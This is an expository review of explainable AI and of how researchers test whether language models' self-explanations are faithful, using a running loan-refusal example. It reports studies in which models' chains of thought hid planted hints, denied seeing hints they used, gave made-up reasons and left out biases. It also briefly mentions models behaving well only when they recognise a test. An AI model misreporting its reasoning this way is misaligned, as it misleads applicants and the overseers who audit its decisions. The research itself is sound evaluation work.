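*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how MYCIN answered questions about its reasoning. The program recorded every goal, the rules it tried for each, and the condition on which a rule failed. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then named its goal, listed three facts it already had, and printed the rule that combined them with the fact it was asking about. The doctor could also type HOW to trace a fact back to the rule that produced it or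 to the doctor's own earlier answer.

A lending program of this kind would refuse applicant B's loan and print the reason: income minus debt is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the rule requires at least 0.3. This explanation is faithful because the program prints the rule it has just applied.

However, a rule trace doesn't justify the rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN. One rule forbids prescribing tetracycline to children under 8 because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens teeth. The program didn't contain this reason, so it couldn't give it to a student. Similarly, B would learn that the pass mark is 0.3 but not why the lender chose it.

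### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Experts wrote MYCIN's rules, but a learning algorithm can also produce a model short enough to print. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use such models. The alternative is to use a black box, a model that is secret or too complicated to understand, and explain it with a second, simpler model. Rudin pointed out that the second model must sometimes fail to match the first, since otherwise it could replace it. The second model may also rely on different inputs. In criminal records, race is correlated with age and past offences, so a simple model could imitate a black box by using race even if the black box never did.

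Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). An algorithm called CORELS produced this model instead:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
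3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and can object to it. CORELS finds the list that minimises

(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included in the list. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS did it for this dataset in under a minute.

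Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that simple models can match complicated ones because of noise. For example, whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness. No model can predict these events, so many different models are about equally accurate, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate for images and language, which have much less of this noise. A photograph of a chair, for instance, always shows a chair.

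The evidence on whether interpretable models predict loan defaults as well as black boxes is mixed. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which scores each input separately and adds up the scores, and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest's data. But *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of many models beat the traditional scorecard by 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Regulated consumer lenders still mostly use scorecards. In separate tests, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors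 They Induce* (2026) found a smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model.

Newer black boxes have widened the accuracy gap with interpretable models on tables of data. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the results of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that rates methods with the Elo system used in chess. The best black box had a rating of 1,957, an additive model called EBM had 1,254, and plain weighted sums had 988. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91 percent of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, but the best method on each dataset also had 21 percent less error than EBM, on average. Still, EBM beat random forests, one of the black boxes that Rudin had in mind in 2018. The benchmark doesn't separate noisy datasets from the rest, so it doesn't refute the argument about noise. But a lender can't assume the simple model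 will be as good, and would have to try both. Rudin suggested requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Even an interpretable model can be too complicated to read. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started from a loan-default model that multiplies 42 inputs, each raised to its own power. They reduced such formulas to short rules and scorecards. In their illustration, applicants get 5 points for heavy credit card use, 3 for a short time in work and 1 for being young, and anyone with at least 6 points counts as risky. An older applicant who uses a credit card heavily and has worked only a short time scores 8, and so counts as risky. The simplified rules often predicted well but ranked applicants differently from the original model. A lender that shows applicants the scorecard therefore has to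 use it to make the decision too, because otherwise it is again explaining one model with another.

A list of rules about single pixels would mean nothing to anyone looking at a photograph, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argued that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. One kind of model that Rudin counts as interpretable compares parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Rudin reported that these models were about as accurate as the networks they came from. People can follow the addition, but a neural network still computes the similarities.

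### Making the decision pass through the explanation

Several other designs also leave part of the calculation opaque but force the decision through a stage that people can read.

In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed a method for text in which one network selects a few passages and a second predicts from those passages alone. Training penalises wrong predictions and long or scattered selections. If B applied by letter, the explanation might be the sentence about income. But because the first network reads the whole letter, it could learn to signal the answer through its choice, for example by selecting a comma in every letter that should lead to refusal.

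Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the form of a weighted sum but let the weights vary from case to case:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each h measures how strongly a concept is present in the input x, and each θ is the weight of that concept for this input. A neural network computes the weights. The explanation consists of the concepts and their weights, and the weighted concepts add up exactly to the output.

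Adding up correctly isn't enough. Take B's income and debt as the concepts. Weights of 5 and −2 give 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is B's score, and suggest that B's income counted strongly in favour. Weights of 0 and 0 also give the right score. To discourage arbitrary weights, training adds a penalty, which for concepts that are simply the inputs is

‖(gradient of f at x) − θ(x)‖

B's gradient is zero for both figures, so the penalty favours setting both weights to zero, which gives B no more information than the gradient did.

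*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a program that builds a separate weighted sum for each new case. A black-box network picks out similar past cases, and the program fits the sum to the network's predictions for them. Across 386 tests, the sums were 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the black box. An applicant refused a loan could check every term of the sum that produced the refusal, but couldn't find out why the network had picked those past borrowers for comparison.

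### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck, people choose the concepts in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the structure as

output = f(g(x))

where g turns the input into concept scores and f uses only those scores. For knee x-rays they used ten concepts from radiology, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and for photographs of birds they used 112, such as wing colour. A doctor who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that score and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes. The edit shows how the network responds, which is different from what would happen if the patient's knee changed.

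Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels. In the joint version, both parts learn together to minimise

(error in the output) + λ × (error in the concepts)

The joint version got 19.9 percent of bird species wrong, the independent version 24.0 percent, and an ordinary network 17.5 percent. On the x-rays, both bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Using readable concepts therefore doesn't always make a network less accurate on images, although someone has to label the concepts in thousands of training pictures.

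The joint version also makes it easier for a concept score to carry information that the concept's name does not reveal, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a lender's bottleneck has one concept, "income exceeds debt", scored from 0 to 1, and f approves anyone who scores at least 0.8. An applicant with a surplus of 0.1 scores 0.6, and one with a surplus of 0.4 scores 0.9. Both scores mean "yes", but only the second applicant gets the loan, because the score also reflects the size of the surplus.

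That leak is fairly harmless. But g takes the whole application as input, and if this includes an address, training could lead g to give a score of 0.9 to people from one district and 0.7 to people with the same finances from another. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so an auditor who checked the concept against the facts would find no mistakes. The explanation given to refused applicants would say that their income exceeds their debt, but would not mention where they live.

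Joint training encourages this because it also adjusts g to reduce the error in the output. As Koh and colleagues note, the joint version may alter the concepts to improve its predictions, and it passes f the raw scores instead of a yes or no. Some of its advantage on birds may come from leakage. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f would remove the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

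B's application would score low on this concept, and the explanation would be that B's income does not exceed B's debt. That is correct but leaves out the pass mark. If B's income rose to just above 0.5, the concept would become true, but the lender would still refuse.

### A separate writer

Hendricks and colleagues took a looser approach in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016). One network identified the species of a bird in a photograph. A second network received the species and a summary of the image, and wrote a sentence explaining, for instance, that the bird was a western grebe because it had a long white neck and a red eye. The second network learned from people's written descriptions of bird photographs. Its training also rewarded sentences that fitted one species better than others.

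In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu and colleagues collected people's written reasons for the answers to a large set of language puzzles. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained networks to give both an answer and a reason by raising the probability of each word in the human-written reason.

Such training rewards plausible explanations, because the people who wrote the examples described the bird or the puzzle and had never seen the network's activations. A network does best in training by writing what a person would say in support of the right answer, whatever its own answer depended on. If a network were trained this way to explain the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, it would do well by mentioning a mane and four legs, since people describe horses that way. Training would treat any mention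 of the tag as an error.

A lender could train a writer on old letters from its loan officers. If the officers usually blamed debt, B's letter would probably blame debt too, even though the lender's network would refuse B without any debt. If the writer receives only the application and the decision, B would get the same letter even if the lender replaced that network with one that refuses B because of an address.

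Camburu and colleagues also tried having one network write the reason first and another choose the answer from that reason alone. The answer then depends on the text, but not necessarily on the argument in it. People tend to phrase reasons for "contradicts" differently from reasons for "follows", so the second network can often get the answer from the phrasing.

### Asking a language model

A language model can explain its decision without a separate writer because it produces the decision and the reasons by the same process, choosing each token based on all the text before it. If a lender gave it B's figures and the rule, the model could explain its decision in three ways.

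| Kind of self-explanation | What B might read |
|---|---|
| Reasons after the answer | Refused. Your debts are too high for your income. |
| Chain of thought before the answer | Income minus debt is −0.3. The minimum is 0.3. Refused. |
| Counterfactual | I would have approved the loan if your income had been 0.8. |

When a model writes its reasons after its answer, the reasons can't have caused the answer. They could still report the cause correctly, but training doesn't ensure that they do. For example, two models could write the same text on every training example, even though one rejects applicants because of low income and the other because of surnames that happen to correlate with low income in the training data. If both give income as the reason, any training method that scores only the text will score them equally, although the second model's reason is false.

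*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That may be too strong, because attention lets a model draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, including the ones from which it produced the answer, so some trace of what caused the answer may be available. But a model can usually write a convincing reason without using that trace, by continuing the text the way a person would.

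Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating such reasons as arguments for a person to weigh, not as reports of how the model decided. A loan officer could check "your debts are too high" against B's file and the lender's rule and see that the reason is misleading. This works only if the officer makes the decision. If the model has already refused the loan, B still needs to know why it did.

A chain of thought is partly different because the model computes the answer from text that includes the reasoning, so the written steps can be part of the cause. In the notation of the concept bottleneck, the answer is f(x, r), where r is the reasoning, rather than f(r), because the model can still read the application x. Koh and colleagues excluded such designs from their bottlenecks because a direct route from input to output means that the concepts no longer control the result. A model could refuse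 B because of B's surname and still write out a neat subtraction as its reasoning.

How much the steps matter probably depends on the task. If a calculation is too long to complete while producing a single token, the model has to write down intermediate results, and its answer then depends on them. B's case takes one subtraction, which a model may not need to write down.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for reasons can also change the decision. Suppose the lender's model refuses B's application without writing any reasoning, and the lender later asks it to think through the application step by step. The chain of thought it writes is part of a second calculation, which might not end in a refusal.

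The counterfactual is easier to check because it is a testable prediction. The lender can change B's income to 0.8, run the model again and see whether it approves, ideally several times because the output can vary. If the model had written "if you had no debt", the same check would show this is false under the lender's rule. A true counterfactual may still be unhelpful. An income of 1 would also get B the loan, but B doesn't need that much. Rudin objected that the best counterfactual is the one easiest for the applicant, which a lender usually can't know. A language model also writes "if your income had been 0.8" without first running itself on the changed application.

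## How is the faithfulness of a self-explanation tested?

Suppose the lender replaces its network with a language model that applies the same rule, and the model tells applicant B, "Your debt was too high." Like the clerk's explanation, this is plausible but misleading, because even with no debt B would score 0.2 and the model would still refuse the loan.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly verifiable if running the model on a particular input settles whether it is true. Counterfactuals such as "You would have got the loan with no debt" qualify, because a tester can rerun the model on the same application with the debt removed. "Your debt was too high" is vaguer. If the model still refused the loan with no debt, a defender could reply that the debt did lower the score. Testers therefore have to decide what an explanation implies before they test it.

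We could also compare the two-unit network's explanation with the formulas. Nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a large language model's decision, so researchers have to judge faithfulness from behaviour, as *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. They have invented several indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions.

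### Planted hints

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues introduced a test in which researchers push a model towards an answer and check whether its explanation admits the influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used this procedure:

1. The model reasons through a multiple-choice question and answers it.
2. The researchers pick one of the other answers at random and add a hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is correct.
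3. The model answers again. The question counts only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. A second language model judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, the chain of thought counts as unfaithful.

For a less obvious hint, the researchers may put the answer in the prompt's metadata, or mark the correct answers in some worked examples with black squares and then put one beside the hinted answer. A word search can't replace the second model, because a chain of thought may mention the hint only in passing. But the second model agreed with Zaman and Srivastava's own labels only 80 percent of the time.

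A loan officer might unintentionally give the model a hint. Suppose the model approves an applicant with a surplus of 0.4, but rejects the same applicant after the officer adds "I expect we'll turn this one down" to the file. If the model's explanation cites only the applicant's debt, it omits the comment that changed the decision.

A failed test may have an innocent cause. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that the model may not have recognised the hint, in which case nobody should expect it to mention one. Zaman and Srivastava add that every short explanation leaves things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. To separate these possibilities, they sampled 128 answers to each question. If n of the answers follow the hint and c of those mention it, the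 chance that at least one of k randomly chosen hint-following answers mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With n = 20 and c = 2, the chance is 10 percent for one answer and 76 percent for ten. Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that if brevity is the cause, more attempts should eventually bring up the hint. The chance did rise for the professor's opinion, but hardly at all for the squares and the metadata.

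This is reasonable evidence that a model can mention some hints. But B receives only one letter, so it doesn't help B that the tenth draft would have mentioned the loan officer's remark.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 chains of thought per problem from a 175-billion-parameter model and altered them in four ways.

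| Change | What the researchers look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn | The answer stays the same | The model had settled on its answer before finishing the reasoning |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there | The answer stays the same | The model ignores what it wrote |
| Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | Accuracy rises above that with no reasoning | The extra computing time helps, whatever the text says |
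| Reword the reasoning | Accuracy falls | The original wording carried hidden information |

For example, in one multiple-choice problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model arrived at 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67 percent, so it was clearly using the written figures. For B, a researcher could change "income minus debt is −0.3" to "income minus debt is 0.4" and see whether the model approves the loan.

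Lanham and colleagues intended each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not to prove that the reasoning is faithful. They also acknowledged that reasoning written after the decision can be faithful. If the model silently subtracts B's debt from B's income and then writes out the same subtraction, cutting the text doesn't change the answer, even though the text correctly describes what the model did. Parcalabescu and Frank objected that the mistake test assumes the model needs its reasoning to get the right answer. A model that can answer from the question alone may ignore a mistake someone else inserted.

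Reasoning can also pass these tests and still omit a cause. Suppose B's surname leads the model to get the subtraction wrong, and it then refuses because of the wrong result. Correcting the figure would change the decision, so the decision depends on the reasoning, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the surname had any effect. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can influence the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions them.

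### Inserted words and changed concepts

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues looked for small insertions that change a model's answer. In one of the e-SNLI language puzzles, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, and explained that not all men are tall. After the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model answered that the sentences contradict each other, which is reasonable, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

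A second network proposed the insertions. For comparison, the researchers inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) later used the random approach, with a GPT model writing 20 insertions for each input.

The inserted word can change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues thought this was probably rare, and that the explanation should mention the word anyway. They warned that the failure rate doesn't measure overall faithfulness, because it covers only explanations of altered inputs and depends on how good the second network is at finding insertions. An explanation could also pass the test just by repeating the whole input, which includes the inserted word.

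Their other test builds a new input from the explanation alone and checks whether the model gives the same answer. It resembles a check for a sufficient reason, but covers one made-up input instead of every possible one. They could build such inputs for fewer than half of the e-SNLI puzzles, because the method relies on explanations that follow a template. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a variant in which a model answers from the explanation, then answers again after a minimal edit meant to reverse the answer.

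Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed whole concepts rather than single words, which are a crude unit for something like a job application. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

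To do this systematically, a second language model lists the concepts in each question and writes versions with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version. The effect of one change is

sum over answers of q × ln(q/p)

where p is an answer's probability before the change and q its probability after. The effect of a concept is the average over its changes. Swapping the genders in the nursing question gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42, and would give 0 if gender made no difference. The researchers then count how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these rates, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter. Because 50 answers are few, a statistical model pools information from similar questions.

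A single faithfulness score can hide a serious omission. Another question was about which of two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. For GPT-3.5, the men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 and appeared as a reason in every explanation. Their wealth had an effect of 0.28 but appeared as a reason in only 2 percent of explanations. The score was still 0.72, partly because the explanations rightly ignored a third concept that had little effect. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore check the figures for each concept.

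Changing one concept at a time also misses effects that require changing several at once. Applicant C, for example, needs both more income and less debt to get the loan, so changing either alone would not affect the decision.

### Which inputs drive the answer and the explanation?

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edited questions or hints. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer, then does the same for each token of the explanation and averages those results across the explanation. CC-SHAP divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of contributions, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

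According to the loan network's Shapley values, B's income accounts for 91 percent of the push towards refusal and B's debt for 9 percent. Suppose the words "your debt was too high" depend 10 percent on income and 90 percent on debt. The score is then only about 0.21, which suggests that the explanation draws on the wrong figure.

However, an explanation can depend on the right input and still be false. "Your income was too high" would depend mostly on income and might score close to 1. Parcalabescu and Frank present a matching pattern as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The measure also relies on Shapley values, and researchers dispute whether these identify the inputs that matter.

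### Preferences implanted by training

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by training a model to follow a rule they chose. For example, they could train a language model on thousands of loan decisions in which income counts three times as much as debt, without stating the rule. They would then ask the model how much weight it gives each figure and compare its answer with the rule.

Training may not teach the model exactly the intended rule, so the researchers should estimate the weights from its choices on new applicants and compare the weights it reports with those estimates. A close match would show that the model can report a preference of this kind. It would be weaker evidence that the model can explain ordinary decisions, whose causes may be more complicated than two fixed weights.

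### Simulatability

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests lose their signal as models improve. Only answers that follow the hint count, so a model that ignores every hint leaves nothing to measure, however poor its explanations are. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs:

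1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question, the counterfactual.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
4. The first model answers the counterfactual, and the researchers check both predictions.

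Over many questions, this gives the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations. The difference is the simulatability gain. Because there is less room for improvement when the predictor is already accurate, Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so they remove 30 percent of the errors. A rise from 90 to 93 percent also gives 0.30. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

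The result depends heavily on the choice of counterfactuals. The table shows two possible explanations and what a predictor would probably conclude from each about three applicants similar to B.

| Income | Debt | Actual decision | Prediction from "your debt was too high" | Prediction from "income must exceed debt by at least 0.3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | refused | approved | refused |
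| 0.9 | 0.5 | approved | refused | approved |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | approved | approved | approved |

The misleading explanation gives the right prediction in the last row, so a test made up of such cases would miss the fault.

Mayne and colleagues object to three kinds of counterfactual in earlier tests. Changing one concept at a time can't show how concepts combine. Random insertions are often irrelevant, and edits by a language model can describe impossible people. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to medical records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. A question that differs too much from the original also tests knowledge the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose a model's explanation gives a hummingbird's weight as 2 grams and a pea's as 1 gram. An observer still can't predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as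 a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the model's estimate of the bill's weight.

They therefore took most counterfactuals from existing datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. After grouping numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, they paired each record with another that differed in at most two features. They balanced the sets so that the true outcomes varied. A seventh dataset, of dilemmas about self-driving cars, needed a separate procedure. They used 7,000 pairs in total, 1,000 from each dataset.

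The score also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0 to 76.9 percent and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, normalized gains of about 0.34 and 0.23. The five predictors ranked the tested models in broadly similar orders, so comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reuses the seven datasets but avoids stronger predictors, because the reasoning can improve their predictions less.

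An explanation might also help for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Without explanations, all five predictors expected the answer to change too often, and explanations reduced this error. As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, but the replacements preserved most of the gain. Another capable model could therefore have written much of what helps a predictor without access to the first model's reasons.

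Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This doesn't prove the explanation caused the errors, since some predictors may have been wrong without it. The overall score is an average, so it can't show whether the particular letter B receives is faithful. An explanation also earns no credit for honest uncertainty. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose, which may well have been true but gave a predictor no useful information.

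### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. Many of these tests change the input and compare the outputs, but language models violate the assumptions this method depends on. The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also ignore the input and rely on general knowledge. For example, it may still name a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expressed one.

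The objection about varying outputs is serious for any test that compares single runs. Suppose a model approves an application 90 percent of the time, and a researcher adds a word that has no effect. A run with the word and a run without it will still disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the explanation will then be counted as unfaithful for not mentioning the word. Matton and colleagues greatly reduce this problem by collecting 50 answers per version.

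Mayne and colleagues estimated how much such variation lowers their own scores. They ran two models repeatedly on every counterfactual and found each model's most common answer to it. A perfect predictor would always give that answer and be wrong only when the model gave a different one.

| Model | Measured normalized gain | Highest possible, given the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.356 | 0.778 |
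| Gemma-3-27B | 0.349 | 0.910 |

Variation therefore explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score (0.222 of 0.644) and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest must have other causes, such as poor explanations or predictors that fail to use good ones.

The point about commas seems weaker. If a comma changed the decision, it was one of the causes, and an explanation that mentions only income and debt omits it. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly concede that if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, and removing those words doesn't change the answer, the explanation is unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues tried three wordings of their instructions on three datasets, and the normalized gain stayed between 0.26 and 0.30, but they didn't vary the punctuation of the applications. Herrewijnen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they set simulatability aside in a footnote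 because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including their own, measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree, and comparing outputs would not reveal this. When they ran eight tests on 11 models, the results for one model on one task ranged from 1 to 65 percent faithful. GPT-2, an older model, hardly reacted to any edit on that task, so it scored 100 percent on the hint test and 0 percent on the test that cut its reasoning short. Zaman and Srivastava also found that, for some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed another test.

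Two tests can disagree and both be correct. A chain of thought can determine the answer and still omit the hint, so it can pass one test and fail the other. An auditor who suspects that surnames affect loans should change the surnames and read the explanations. B mainly wants to know what would change the decision, and simulatability comes closest to measuring that. B would be satisfied if the model's behaviour matched the explanation's predictions, even if a separate process produced the explanation. That would not satisfy someone who suspects that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

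## Are the self-explanations of language models faithful?

Whether a model's self-explanations are faithful enough depends on how they will be used. A regulator studying thousands of loan decisions may only need explanations that are informative on average. Applicant B has a single letter and needs to know whether to rely on it. An investigator who suspects a model of concealing something needs explanations that stay accurate even when the model has a reason to mislead. Experiments support the first use fairly well and the second much less, and researchers have hardly begun to test the third.

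### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint planted in the prompt could change a model's answer while its explanation gave other reasons. The problem persisted in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which such models used a hint but wrote that they had seen none. Chen and colleagues also ran hint tests in their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

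Newer models often ignore planted hints, so researchers have looked for influences that nobody planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model read 30 applications per task and proposed features that might affect decisions, such as religion or a formal tone. A language model then wrote two versions of every application for each feature, one with it and one without. The study compared the decisions of seven models on up to 2,500 such pairs. It reported an unmentioned bias if the feature shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if the model gave it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

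Two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, explaining that the ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 approvals. When the two versions received different decisions, the explanations cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time.

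Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan task, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Two Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Across the three tasks, every gender effect unmentioned in the models' reasoning favoured women, and every unmentioned ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed these effects.

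With shifts this small, religion made no difference to most applicants' results, so explanations that left it out were accurate in those cases. The researchers also collected only one answer per version, so some of the flips may have been ordinary variation between runs. The pattern over thousands of applications is solid evidence of an unmentioned influence, but it doesn't show which applicants' results were affected.

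The researchers' way of counting mentions also favoured some models. Grok 4.1 Fast often remarked on applicants' backgrounds, and in loan cases it might add that they were irrelevant to the financial decision. The researchers counted such remarks as mentions, so they excluded the feature from the list of unmentioned biases. But if an applicant's background did affect the decision, saying it was irrelevant would mislead the applicant more than not mentioning it.

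### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used pairs of ordinary factual questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, correctly explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the researchers reversed the question, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its explanation was that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. Either explanation might be acceptable on its own, but the model can't have been applying both rules.

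The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten answers per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. The rate was 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs (0.04 percent) with a reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens. Its rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens, because it less often responded that it lacked the information and sometimes gave made-up reasons for an answer.

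Some of these contradictions may have a more innocent cause, since rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only a changed fact, such as a different release date for the same film. In another 18 percent, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. Unclear questions had also inflated the rate of unfaithful pairs. Removing ambiguous pairs lowered the range across models from 3.2–19.6 percent to 0.04–13.5 percent.

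These low rates probably don't apply to lending. Contradictions about whether a river is south of a salt flat are easy to catch because the question has a factual answer. But a loan officer can call the same debt worrying or manageable without contradicting any fact, and Claude Sonnet 4 did both.

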